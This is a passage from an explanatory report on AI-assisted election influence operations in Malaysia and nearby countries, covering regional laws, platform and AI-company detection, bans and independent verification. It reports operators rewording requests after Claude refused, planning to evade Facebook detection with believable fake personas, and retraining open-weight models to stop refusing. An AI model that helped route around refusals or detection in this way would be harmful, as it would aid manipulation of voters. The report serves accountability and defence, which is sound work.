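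The unknown client is probably the bigger problem. A seller can replace its accounts, but exposure could end the career of a politician who hired one. Malaysia's Election Offences Act requires candidates to report their spending after a vote but does not require parties to publish theirs, so a party could hire a seller a year ahead and keep the payment out of every candidate's spending report. Requiring parties to publish the names of their campaign suppliers would address this more directly than an AI law. It would not catch a wealthy supporter who paid in secret, but it would give investigators records to compare with a seller's.

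From 2022 to mid-January 2026, Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, asked platforms to remove 5,409 deepfakes and manipulated images and 59,967 other pieces of false content, or about 44 items a day. Platforms removed 92 percent of the deepfakes and manipulated images and 87 percent of the other content, according to Newswav. The figures don't include how long each removal took, which matters in a short campaign, or what share of the removals concerned politics. Removing individual posts also leaves a network's accounts free to publish more.

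The deadlines after an election are also short. A losing candidate in Malaysia generally has 21 days from the official publication of the result to challenge it in court, and would need to connect an offence to the winner or show that misconduct was widespread enough to affect the result. After 74 days, the government still could not say who had paid for the Malaysian platform. If someone ran a similar operation during GE16 and investigators worked at the same speed, the deadline would pass long before they had evidence.

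Fulcrum proposes that the Election Commission and the MCMC set up a channel where voters and parties can report suspected deepfakes during a campaign. Officials, platforms and fact-checkers would save copies and agree on a response. The channel would work best for a single viral video. A network of fake accounts may contain no post that looks false on its own, so somebody would have to monitor it before the campaign begins.

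### Rules in neighbouring countries

Other governments in the region have taken several approaches, from disclosure rules for one election to general AI laws.

| Country | What the rule requires | When it applies | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | Candidates and parties disclose AI use in campaign material and register official accounts | The 2025 elections | By the election commission, with mixed results |
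| Singapore | Nobody may publish realistic deepfakes of candidates as election advertising | From the formal call for an election until polls close | Orders to individuals, platforms and internet providers, backed by fines or prison |
| Vietnam | AI providers and users label certain AI-made content | All year, since 1 March 2026 | Older systems have extra time to comply |
| Indonesia | Candidates may not use AI to alter their official pictures excessively | Elections after the January 2025 ruling | Little practice before the 2029 national election |
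| Thailand | Candidates and parties notify officials of campaign accounts; general bans on deception | Mainly election periods | General election and computer crime laws |

#### Philippines

The Philippine election commission, Comelec, adopted Resolution 11064 in September 2024. The resolution required campaigns to disclose AI use and tried to address deepfakes, fake accounts and bots. Fulcrum says that enforcement was imperfect and that civil-society groups raised concerns about free speech and registration, but it still considers the resolution a tested template for Malaysia.

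Operation High Five shows the limits of that template. Comm&Sense's TikTok channels began praising President Marcos in mid-February 2025, days after the official Senate campaign opened. Comelec's rules on fake accounts should have discouraged this, but OpenAI, not Comelec, exposed the operation, a month after the vote. Someone running dozens of fake accounts has no reason to declare that AI wrote the comments. Marcos was also not on the ballot, so praise for him did not clearly count as a candidate's campaign material.

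Disclosure works better for campaigns that operate openly. UMNO's youth wing, for instance, could easily label its AI-made posters, and a rival could complain if it didn't. The main benefit of labels might be to make unlabelled material look more suspicious, but voters could instead trust a hidden operation's posts more because they have no label.

#### Singapore

Singapore's Parliament passed its deepfake ban in October 2024, in time for the May 2025 general election. The ban covers online election advertising that shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, the content must be realistic enough that some members of the public would probably believe it, and candidates can ask officials to review a suspected deepfake. The official in charge of the election can order people, social media services and internet providers to remove or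 block the content, according to the digital ministry's *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections*. A platform that disobeys an order faces a fine of up to S$1 million.

The ban is easy to apply because officials only have to establish whether a candidate really said or did something, not whether a political argument is misleading. But it misses most of the suspicious content described earlier. The 20 or so fake accounts in the 2025 election used AI-generated faces of ordinary people, not candidates. The hundreds of AI-made videos that CNA found on YouTube and TikTok appeared after the election, when the ban no longer applied.

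Singapore has other laws for hidden networks. In July 2024 the government used its 2021 foreign interference law to order five platforms to block 95 accounts it linked to the exiled Chinese businessman Guo Wengui. That October it blocked ten fake news sites, before any of them had run a major campaign against the country. These actions are the closest regional precedents for acting against a network like the one in Malaysia. The laws also give the government a great deal of power. Appeals against many orders under the foreign interference law go to a special tribunal, and the ordinary courts have only a limited role.

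#### Vietnam

Vietnam's National Assembly passed a general AI law in December 2025. It took effect on 1 March 2026, two weeks before a national election that the Communist Party controlled. The law requires labels on AI-made audio, images and video that could mislead people about real persons or events. Most systems already in use had another year to comply, so the 2026 election was a weak test of the law.

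The law barely covers short written comments, the main product of Operation High Five. A separate Vietnamese decree, in force since December 2024, requires social media platforms to verify users by phone or identity number before they can post. This might make fake accounts more expensive, though cheap verifications remain plentiful in Malaysia despite its SIM card registration rules. Identity checks also make it easier for the Vietnamese state to find its critics.

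#### Indonesia and Thailand

In January 2025, Indonesia's Constitutional Court ruled that the pictures candidates use to present themselves must be genuine and recent, without excessive manipulation by AI. The ruling might restrict a future campaign that flatters its candidate as Prabowo Subianto's did in 2024, though it may still allow a cartoon that nobody would mistake for a photograph. Election officials could also easily disagree about what counts as "excessive".

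Indonesia's election commission had already limited how many official accounts a campaign could register, with a cap of 20 per platform in 2024. The limit did little to restrain buzzers, who work from unofficial accounts, and may have given campaigns another reason to rely on them.

Thailand has relied on older laws. Its election law punishes deception and false statements meant to influence votes, and its Computer Crime Act punishes people who put certain kinds of false information online. These laws apply whether or not AI produced the content, so they can cover new technology without amendment. But they are broad enough to be used against ordinary political criticism, as the country's recent history shows.

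### The dispute over "fake news" laws

The main objection to stronger laws is that governments use them against critics. Shortly before Malaysia's 2018 election, Najib Razak's government passed the Anti-Fake News Act, with penalties of up to six years in prison. During the campaign, police investigated opposition leader Mahathir Mohamad under the law after he claimed that somebody had sabotaged his plane. Mahathir won the election, and Parliament repealed the law in 2019.

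That year Singapore passed a law that lets ministers order corrections to online statements they consider false. Ong and Tapsell, who studied the 2019 elections in Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand, warned that the Singaporean and Malaysian laws were tempting models for neighbouring governments. They found that incumbents used campaign and social media rules to their advantage and that officials penalised opposition candidates more often. In Thailand, for instance, police had accused the opposition leader Thanathorn Juangroongruangkit of a computer crime over a Facebook broadcast that criticised the military government.

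Ong and Tapsell relied mostly on interviews and observation, so their work does not measure how often the opposition broke the rules. A government could reply that it punished more opposition candidates because more of them committed offences. But Ong and Tapsell also found that state officials and legislators in all three countries had produced disinformation themselves, so those officials had an obvious reason not to enforce the rules evenly.

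Malaysian authorities have also used section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act against critics. In 2018 a court convicted the graphic artist Fahmi Reza for depicting Najib as a clown. In 2021 prosecutors charged the activist Heidy Quah over a Facebook post about conditions in an immigration detention centre, but a court threw out the charge the next year. Both had criticised the state under their own names, not through a hidden network.

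Website blocking raises a similar problem. Business Today's *MCMC says action taken is guided by Communication Act* (2023) describes the MCMC's response to a report that the communications minister had told it to block sites. On 11 August 2023, the day before elections in six states, the regulator said it was acting under the law and had to assist other agencies, but would not comment further until the investigations ended. Voters therefore could not judge the reasons for the blocks before they voted, even if every block was lawful.

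ARTICLE 19 (2026), a free-expression organisation, objected to the Cybercrimes Bill together with two Malaysian groups, the Centre for Independent Journalism and Sinar Project. They said the authorities had already used the communications, cybersecurity and online safety laws to prosecute dissent and target journalists, human rights defenders and ordinary users. They argued that the bill's vague language would make such misuse more likely.

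Deputy prime minister Ahmad Zahid Hamidi replied that the bill contains checks and balances. He told MPs that none of its powers is absolute and that officers cannot search computers and data arbitrarily, according to The Star's *Dewan Rakyat passes Bill to prosecute complex cyber threats better* (2026). He also said it would not override existing laws such as the Official Secrets Act, Bernama reported. This is only partly reassuring, because journalists already risk prosecution under that Act. The limits on searches matter more, but they cannot protect someone whose post counts as a crime because the law defines the offence too broadly.

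An election law doesn't have to let officials decide what is true. Singapore's deepfake ban comes close to avoiding this, because it covers only fabricated words and actions of candidates and ends when the polls close. A ban on selling fake engagement would be safer still for critics, since it would punish a commercial service without restricting anyone's opinion. Lawmakers would have to write it carefully to protect dissidents, who often need anonymous accounts, and volunteers who share a hashtag.

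Another proposal, from communications minister Fahmi Fadzil, is to penalise platforms instead of users when deepfakes remain widespread, The Sun Malaysia reports. Users would not have to fear prison. But a platform that faces fines for leaving content up, and none for removing too much, has a reason to delete legitimate criticism as well. Publishing every removal request, including who made it and why, would help outsiders notice if most requests protected the government.

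Some proposals avoid restricting speech. Jalli and Jamaluddin recommended in 2024 that Malaysia set up an independent fact-checking body, invest in AI tools for it and teach people to assess information. Khairy Jamaluddin is a former Malaysian minister, so the idea has come from within the political establishment as well as from activists. But fact-checkers would do little against bought views or sincere-looking opinions.

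### When an operation appears to favour the incumbent

The Malaysian case is especially awkward for the government because a million views were requested for the prime minister's account and the operator sought a contract with the MCMC, the regulator investigating the case. Fahmi Fadzil, the minister responsible for the MCMC, belongs to the prime minister's party.

If the MCMC finds no link to the government, many opposition supporters will doubt the result, even if the investigation is careful. If it does find a link, its staff will have to report it to a minister whose party leader could lose office. Neow proposed investigating with the police, which would bring in more expertise, but the police also answer to a minister in Anwar's cabinet.

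Teo's invitation to MPs does not solve this, because an MP can pass on suspicious posts but cannot make X hand over login records or BBS produce a customer list. A parliamentary committee with opposition members, or a commission led by a judge, would be more credible if it could summon witnesses and obtain records. It could then publish its findings without waiting for enough evidence to prosecute.

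A congressional inquiry in the Philippines obtained testimony from pro-Duterte bloggers about a training seminar in Beijing, which no AI disclosure rule would have revealed. But such inquiries can be partisan. A cousin of President Marcos led the House of Representatives at the time, and the inquiry concentrated on the president's opponents.

The incumbent also has an interest in how strict any new AI rules are. On 18 July 2026 Anwar launched PMX AI, a digital double that looks and sounds like him, answers questions over WhatsApp and gathers voters' opinions. Fulcrum notes that the tool, an initiative of Anwar's party, also helps people use government services, which makes it harder to separate public service from campaigning. PMX AI openly represents Anwar, so it is not an influence operation, and a rule that merely required labels would hardly affect it. A ban worded like Singapore's might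 stop the party from using it in campaign advertising, because the double can say things that Anwar never said.

Lawmakers should also avoid punishing politicians just because an operation favoured them. Somebody who wanted to embarrass Anwar could buy a million fake views for his account and then report them. Investigators should have to show that the politician or their staff ordered, paid for or knowingly accepted the service. That standard would make convictions rarer, but without it an opponent could cheaply frame a politician.

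## Can AI companies and social media platforms stop this?

AI companies and social media platforms can slow influence operations and make them more expensive, but can't reliably stop them. Each company sees only part of an operation, and an operator who loses an account can open another or switch to a different AI model.

### What each company can see

While someone prepares an operation, an AI company sees their requests, any documents they uploaded and the model's replies, along with sign-up details that may be false. Anthropic says its view of an operation ends once the content goes live. After that, it relies on public posts, news reports and data from other companies.

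Social media platforms such as X can tell when an account was opened, which internet addresses it uses and how many real people saw its posts. They usually can't tell which software wrote a post or who paid for it.

One case in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) shows why this division matters. Operators in China uploaded a work report to ChatGPT about how to avoid detection on Facebook. They planned to give their accounts believable daily lives, keep backups, and separate the accounts' activity to hide the coordination. Facebook's investigators could have used the work report to look for the accounts, but OpenAI had it, and OpenAI had no access to Facebook's login records.

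| Who | What they can usually see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Requests, uploaded documents, drafts, refusals | Who reads the content; work done with other AI models |
| Social media platform | Logins, posting times, links between accounts, real views | The operator's instructions, software and contracts |
| Web host | Who rents a server and which sites share it | How the operator produces and promotes the articles |
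| Journalists and researchers | Public posts, copied text, repeated faces and voices | The companies' private records |

The client may not appear in any of these records, because a client can pay the seller directly and never open an account.

Operators also divide work between different companies' AI models. The Bangladeshi operator who produced false stories for livestreams had Claude write at least 1,500 image prompts. Claude couldn't generate the images, so another company's model probably did. That company might have seen only the image requests, not the false stories the images were meant to illustrate.

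Companies can fill some of these gaps by warning each other. After OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform, Anthropic found an operator in Kenya who was using Claude to write pro-government posts in batches of 50. The operator also used this method to advertise shops.

### What AI companies can do

Claude's refusals led the Malaysian operator to reword requests, so stopping the operation depended on finding the account and banning it.

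Influence operations are difficult to detect because their accounts are rare. Suppose an AI company has ten million accounts, of which 100 belong to influence operators. A detector that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand ordinary accounts will flag 90 operators and about 10,000 innocent users. Investigators would have to examine about 112 accounts for each operator they found. Many of the innocent users would probably be people whose work resembles an operator's, such as translators, campaign staff and social media managers.

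A ban also doesn't undo the work the model has already done. The Malaysian operator may still have the voter-targeting system and dashboards that Claude helped build, and these might run without Claude. In Bangladesh, the operator's software scheduled YouTube videos a month or more ahead, so some could have appeared after the ban unless YouTube removed them.

Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to open new accounts and has built detectors that look for the operation's typical behaviour. The operator's software always asked for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. This pattern would be easy to recognise, but the operator could easily change it.

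When a company bans an operator early, it loses the ability to observe the operation. If Anthropic had let the Malaysian operator continue, it might have learned who the client was, but the operator would have kept using Claude to help manipulate voters.

AI companies can share indicators, such as domains and account names, so that others can act where they can't. Anthropic does not mention telling X in its account of the Malaysian case, but in its account of the Bangladeshi case it says it shared indicators with the relevant platforms "as in the other operations described here". X therefore probably received the Malaysian indicators, but Anthropic did not say when.

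### Where banned operators can go

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in September 2026 that the company had seen some actors move to open-source models when its safeguards or bans caused too much friction, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*. He was discussing surveillance; Mali's government, for instance, ended up running a surveillance platform locally with other models. Anthropic has not said what the Malaysian operator did after the ban.

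Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer sends no requests to an AI company, so no AI company can detect or ban them. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing. Work that a small model can do, such as rewriting news, would be easy to move to an open-weight model. Programming a complicated platform would be harder to move if the best available open-weight model was much weaker than Claude.

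Some operators seem to prefer the American companies' models anyway. OpenAI had previously reported that China's covert online operations emphasise locally run Chinese models. Yet the two groups in its June report used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach ChatGPT from China, where OpenAI doesn't offer it. OpenAI could not determine why. If they found ChatGPT more convenient or better at English, the ban made their work harder, but bans will have less effect as open-weight models improve. Platforms would then have to find more of these operations without help from AI companies.

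### What X did about the Malaysian accounts

X does not appear to have commented publicly on the Malaysian accounts as of late November 2026. It may have suspended them without an announcement. X labels suspended profiles, so anyone can check by looking up the account names Anthropic published.

X can find much larger networks. In August 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's disclosure, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. About 200 of them had posted in ways that X thought could manipulate the American debate about AI and energy. X gave no details about the operators, their links to China, the reach of their posts or what the other accounts were doing.

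This left outsiders with little to check. *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026) reported the same announcement, and its headline presented the foreign link as established, although X had called the accounts only "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts". X shares an owner with the AI developer xAI, which runs large data centres, so it had an interest in the debate it said the accounts were manipulating.

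### How platform policies have changed in the region

Outsiders have often had to find suspicious accounts for the platforms. In the cases described earlier, YouTube, TikTok and Meta removed channels, accounts or pages after journalists at CNA or AFP contacted them. Finding such accounts has become harder for outsiders.

In January 2025, five months after closing CrowdTangle, Meta announced its retreat from fact-checking. The retreat began in the United States but worried Meta's partners in other countries. US funding cuts also hit the Manila office of Internews, a non-profit that supported disinformation research and published a monthly newsletter on influence operations in the Philippines, according to the Influence Industry Project.

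X ended free access to its data for most researchers in 2023. In December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. The EU law behind the fine covers risks within the EU, so it would do little to help someone studying fake accounts in GE16.

Even when platforms act, they may not reveal whom an operation supported, as with TikTok's removals before the 2025 Philippine midterms.

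Cabato points out that platforms concentrate their removals around elections, while operators post all year. Much of the pro-Duterte content on TikTok looks like entertainment, including AI-generated pictures of monuments that don't exist. TikTok's rules prohibit AI-generated political endorsements, but these pictures don't explicitly endorse a candidate. In Malaysia, a platform that waited for the official two-week campaign could face accounts that had been gaining followers for a year.

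Meta publishes information about political advertising, but only what campaigns declare. Marcos registered no Facebook ads in the 2022 presidential race, although fake accounts and other inauthentic activity in his favour were widespread.

Changes in the platforms' election teams are harder to track because companies seldom publish how many people work on a particular Southeast Asian vote. The EU requires the largest platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. Similar figures for Malay, Tamil and Tagalog would show whether a platform was prepared to check political content in those languages, though a moderator who speaks Malay doesn't necessarily work on elections.

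### How OpenAI's 2026 disclosures compare

In its June report, OpenAI matched comments and cartoons made with ChatGPT to posts on X, then looked at how the accounts behaved. Some reposted each other's material, and accounts from two apparently separate groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. One account had also shared images of President Marcos that the Nine–emdash Line operation had used, but OpenAI said this was not enough to prove the two operations were connected.

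OpenAI's August investigation, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), also began with AI-generated posts, but it led to a website whose text OpenAI's models had not written. The site belonged to the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel that published a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles credited to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies. One, about migration, was credited to an Australian professor of food science.

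| | OpenAI, June | OpenAI, August | Anthropic on Malaysia, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was behind it | Operators likely in China; one group probably worked at a private company with provincial government clients | Operators very likely in Russia; no organisation identified | BBS, an Istanbul company that denies involvement |
| What readers can check | Screenshots of posts | A named website and Telegram channels; copied articles and their originals | Domains, server addresses, code repositories and account names |
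| What the company did not publish | ChatGPT conversations and a full list of accounts | ChatGPT conversations and account records | Claude conversations and most of the reasoning behind the link to BBS |
| Breakout Scale | Category One | Lower end of Category Three | Category Two |

The August disclosure is the easiest for readers to check, because anyone can compare the institute's articles with the originals. But the copied articles don't prove that the people using ChatGPT were in Russia, which readers have to take largely on trust. OpenAI also admitted that some real people in Israel may have represented the institute, and that it couldn't determine how they were connected to the operators.

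Anthropic gave technical investigators more to work with than OpenAI did in June. But it also named a company, which made its accusation more damaging, so the reasoning it left out matters more.

### Relying on a company's own account

Critics can fairly object that the public learns about these operations from the company whose product the operators misused. That company chooses which cases to publish, when to publish them and how much evidence to include.

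Anthropic says it selected its "most notable and novel" cases, not typical ones, so the report is a poor basis for estimating how common election manipulation is or how often Claude helps with it.

In choosing when to disclose the platform, Anthropic, a private American company, was also deciding what Malaysian voters should know. It may have known about the platform before the Johor and Negeri Sembilan elections, but it did not say when it found the account. An earlier disclosure could have warned voters, or it could have influenced the campaigns with claims nobody had time to check.

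AI companies also have commercial interests in these disclosures. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when its report appeared, according to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. The report might reassure investors that Anthropic catches people who misuse Claude, but Claude's role in building an election-manipulation platform does not reflect well on the company.

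OpenAI had a more direct interest in its June case. One of the two groups was criticising data centres, which OpenAI needs, and accounts linked to the other had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI acknowledged that Americans had legitimate concerns about data centres and that most of the posts attracted little or no engagement. Even so, supporters of data centres could use such a report to dismiss real opponents as Chinese propagandists. A disclosure can have political effects even if the operation had none. In Malaysia, for example, Wan Saiful Wan Jan raised Anthropic's report in Parliament.

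John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that AI companies were making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. He was talking about how companies decide what counts as safe use of AI, but the concern also applies to how they decide what to disclose during an election.

The best reply is that nobody else could have seen so much of the Malaysian operation while the operator was still building it. X might have noticed the fake accounts, but it would not have seen the operator drafting dossiers or asking Claude for help with a million artificial views. If Anthropic had banned the account quietly, Malaysians might never have learned about the operation.

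That is a strong argument for publishing, but it doesn't show that Anthropic identified the right company. Because only Anthropic has the records, it is more important that someone else check them. Outsiders also sometimes find an operation first. Anthropic began investigating the pro-Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, which investigate Russian influence. Their reporting also independently confirmed who was involved.

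### What outside checking would require

An outside examiner would need records from both Anthropic and X. They could start by comparing Claude's drafts with the articles on Malaysia Pulse. If Claude's text repeatedly appeared on the site soon after the operator requested it, that would confirm the account supplied the site.

X's records could then show whether one operator ran the accounts on Anthropic's list and whether real Malaysians saw their posts.

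To check the link to BBS, the examiner would need to know who paid for the domains and servers and who contributed to the code repositories. BBS's staff records and invoices could help show whether the platform was a company project or the work of a former associate. The examiner should report on each claim separately, because the evidence might prove that BBS's servers hosted the platform without proving that the company's owners approved it or that a Malaysian client paid for it.

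To check whether Anthropic selects its cases fairly, an examiner would have to look beyond the Malaysian records at a random sample of its unpublished investigations, including those that led to mistaken bans.

The MCMC would be a poor choice as the only examiner, both because it has a conflict of interest and because giving the dossiers to a government body could further harm the people accused in them. This risk might be a reason for Anthropic to limit what it shares with the regulator, but it doesn't explain the lack of a reply.

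A court-appointed expert or an independent research group could examine the records confidentially and publish its conclusions without releasing voters' data or the dossiers. Anthropic and X would first have to agree to preserve the records, because companies often delete old data and an inquiry might not begin until after GE16.
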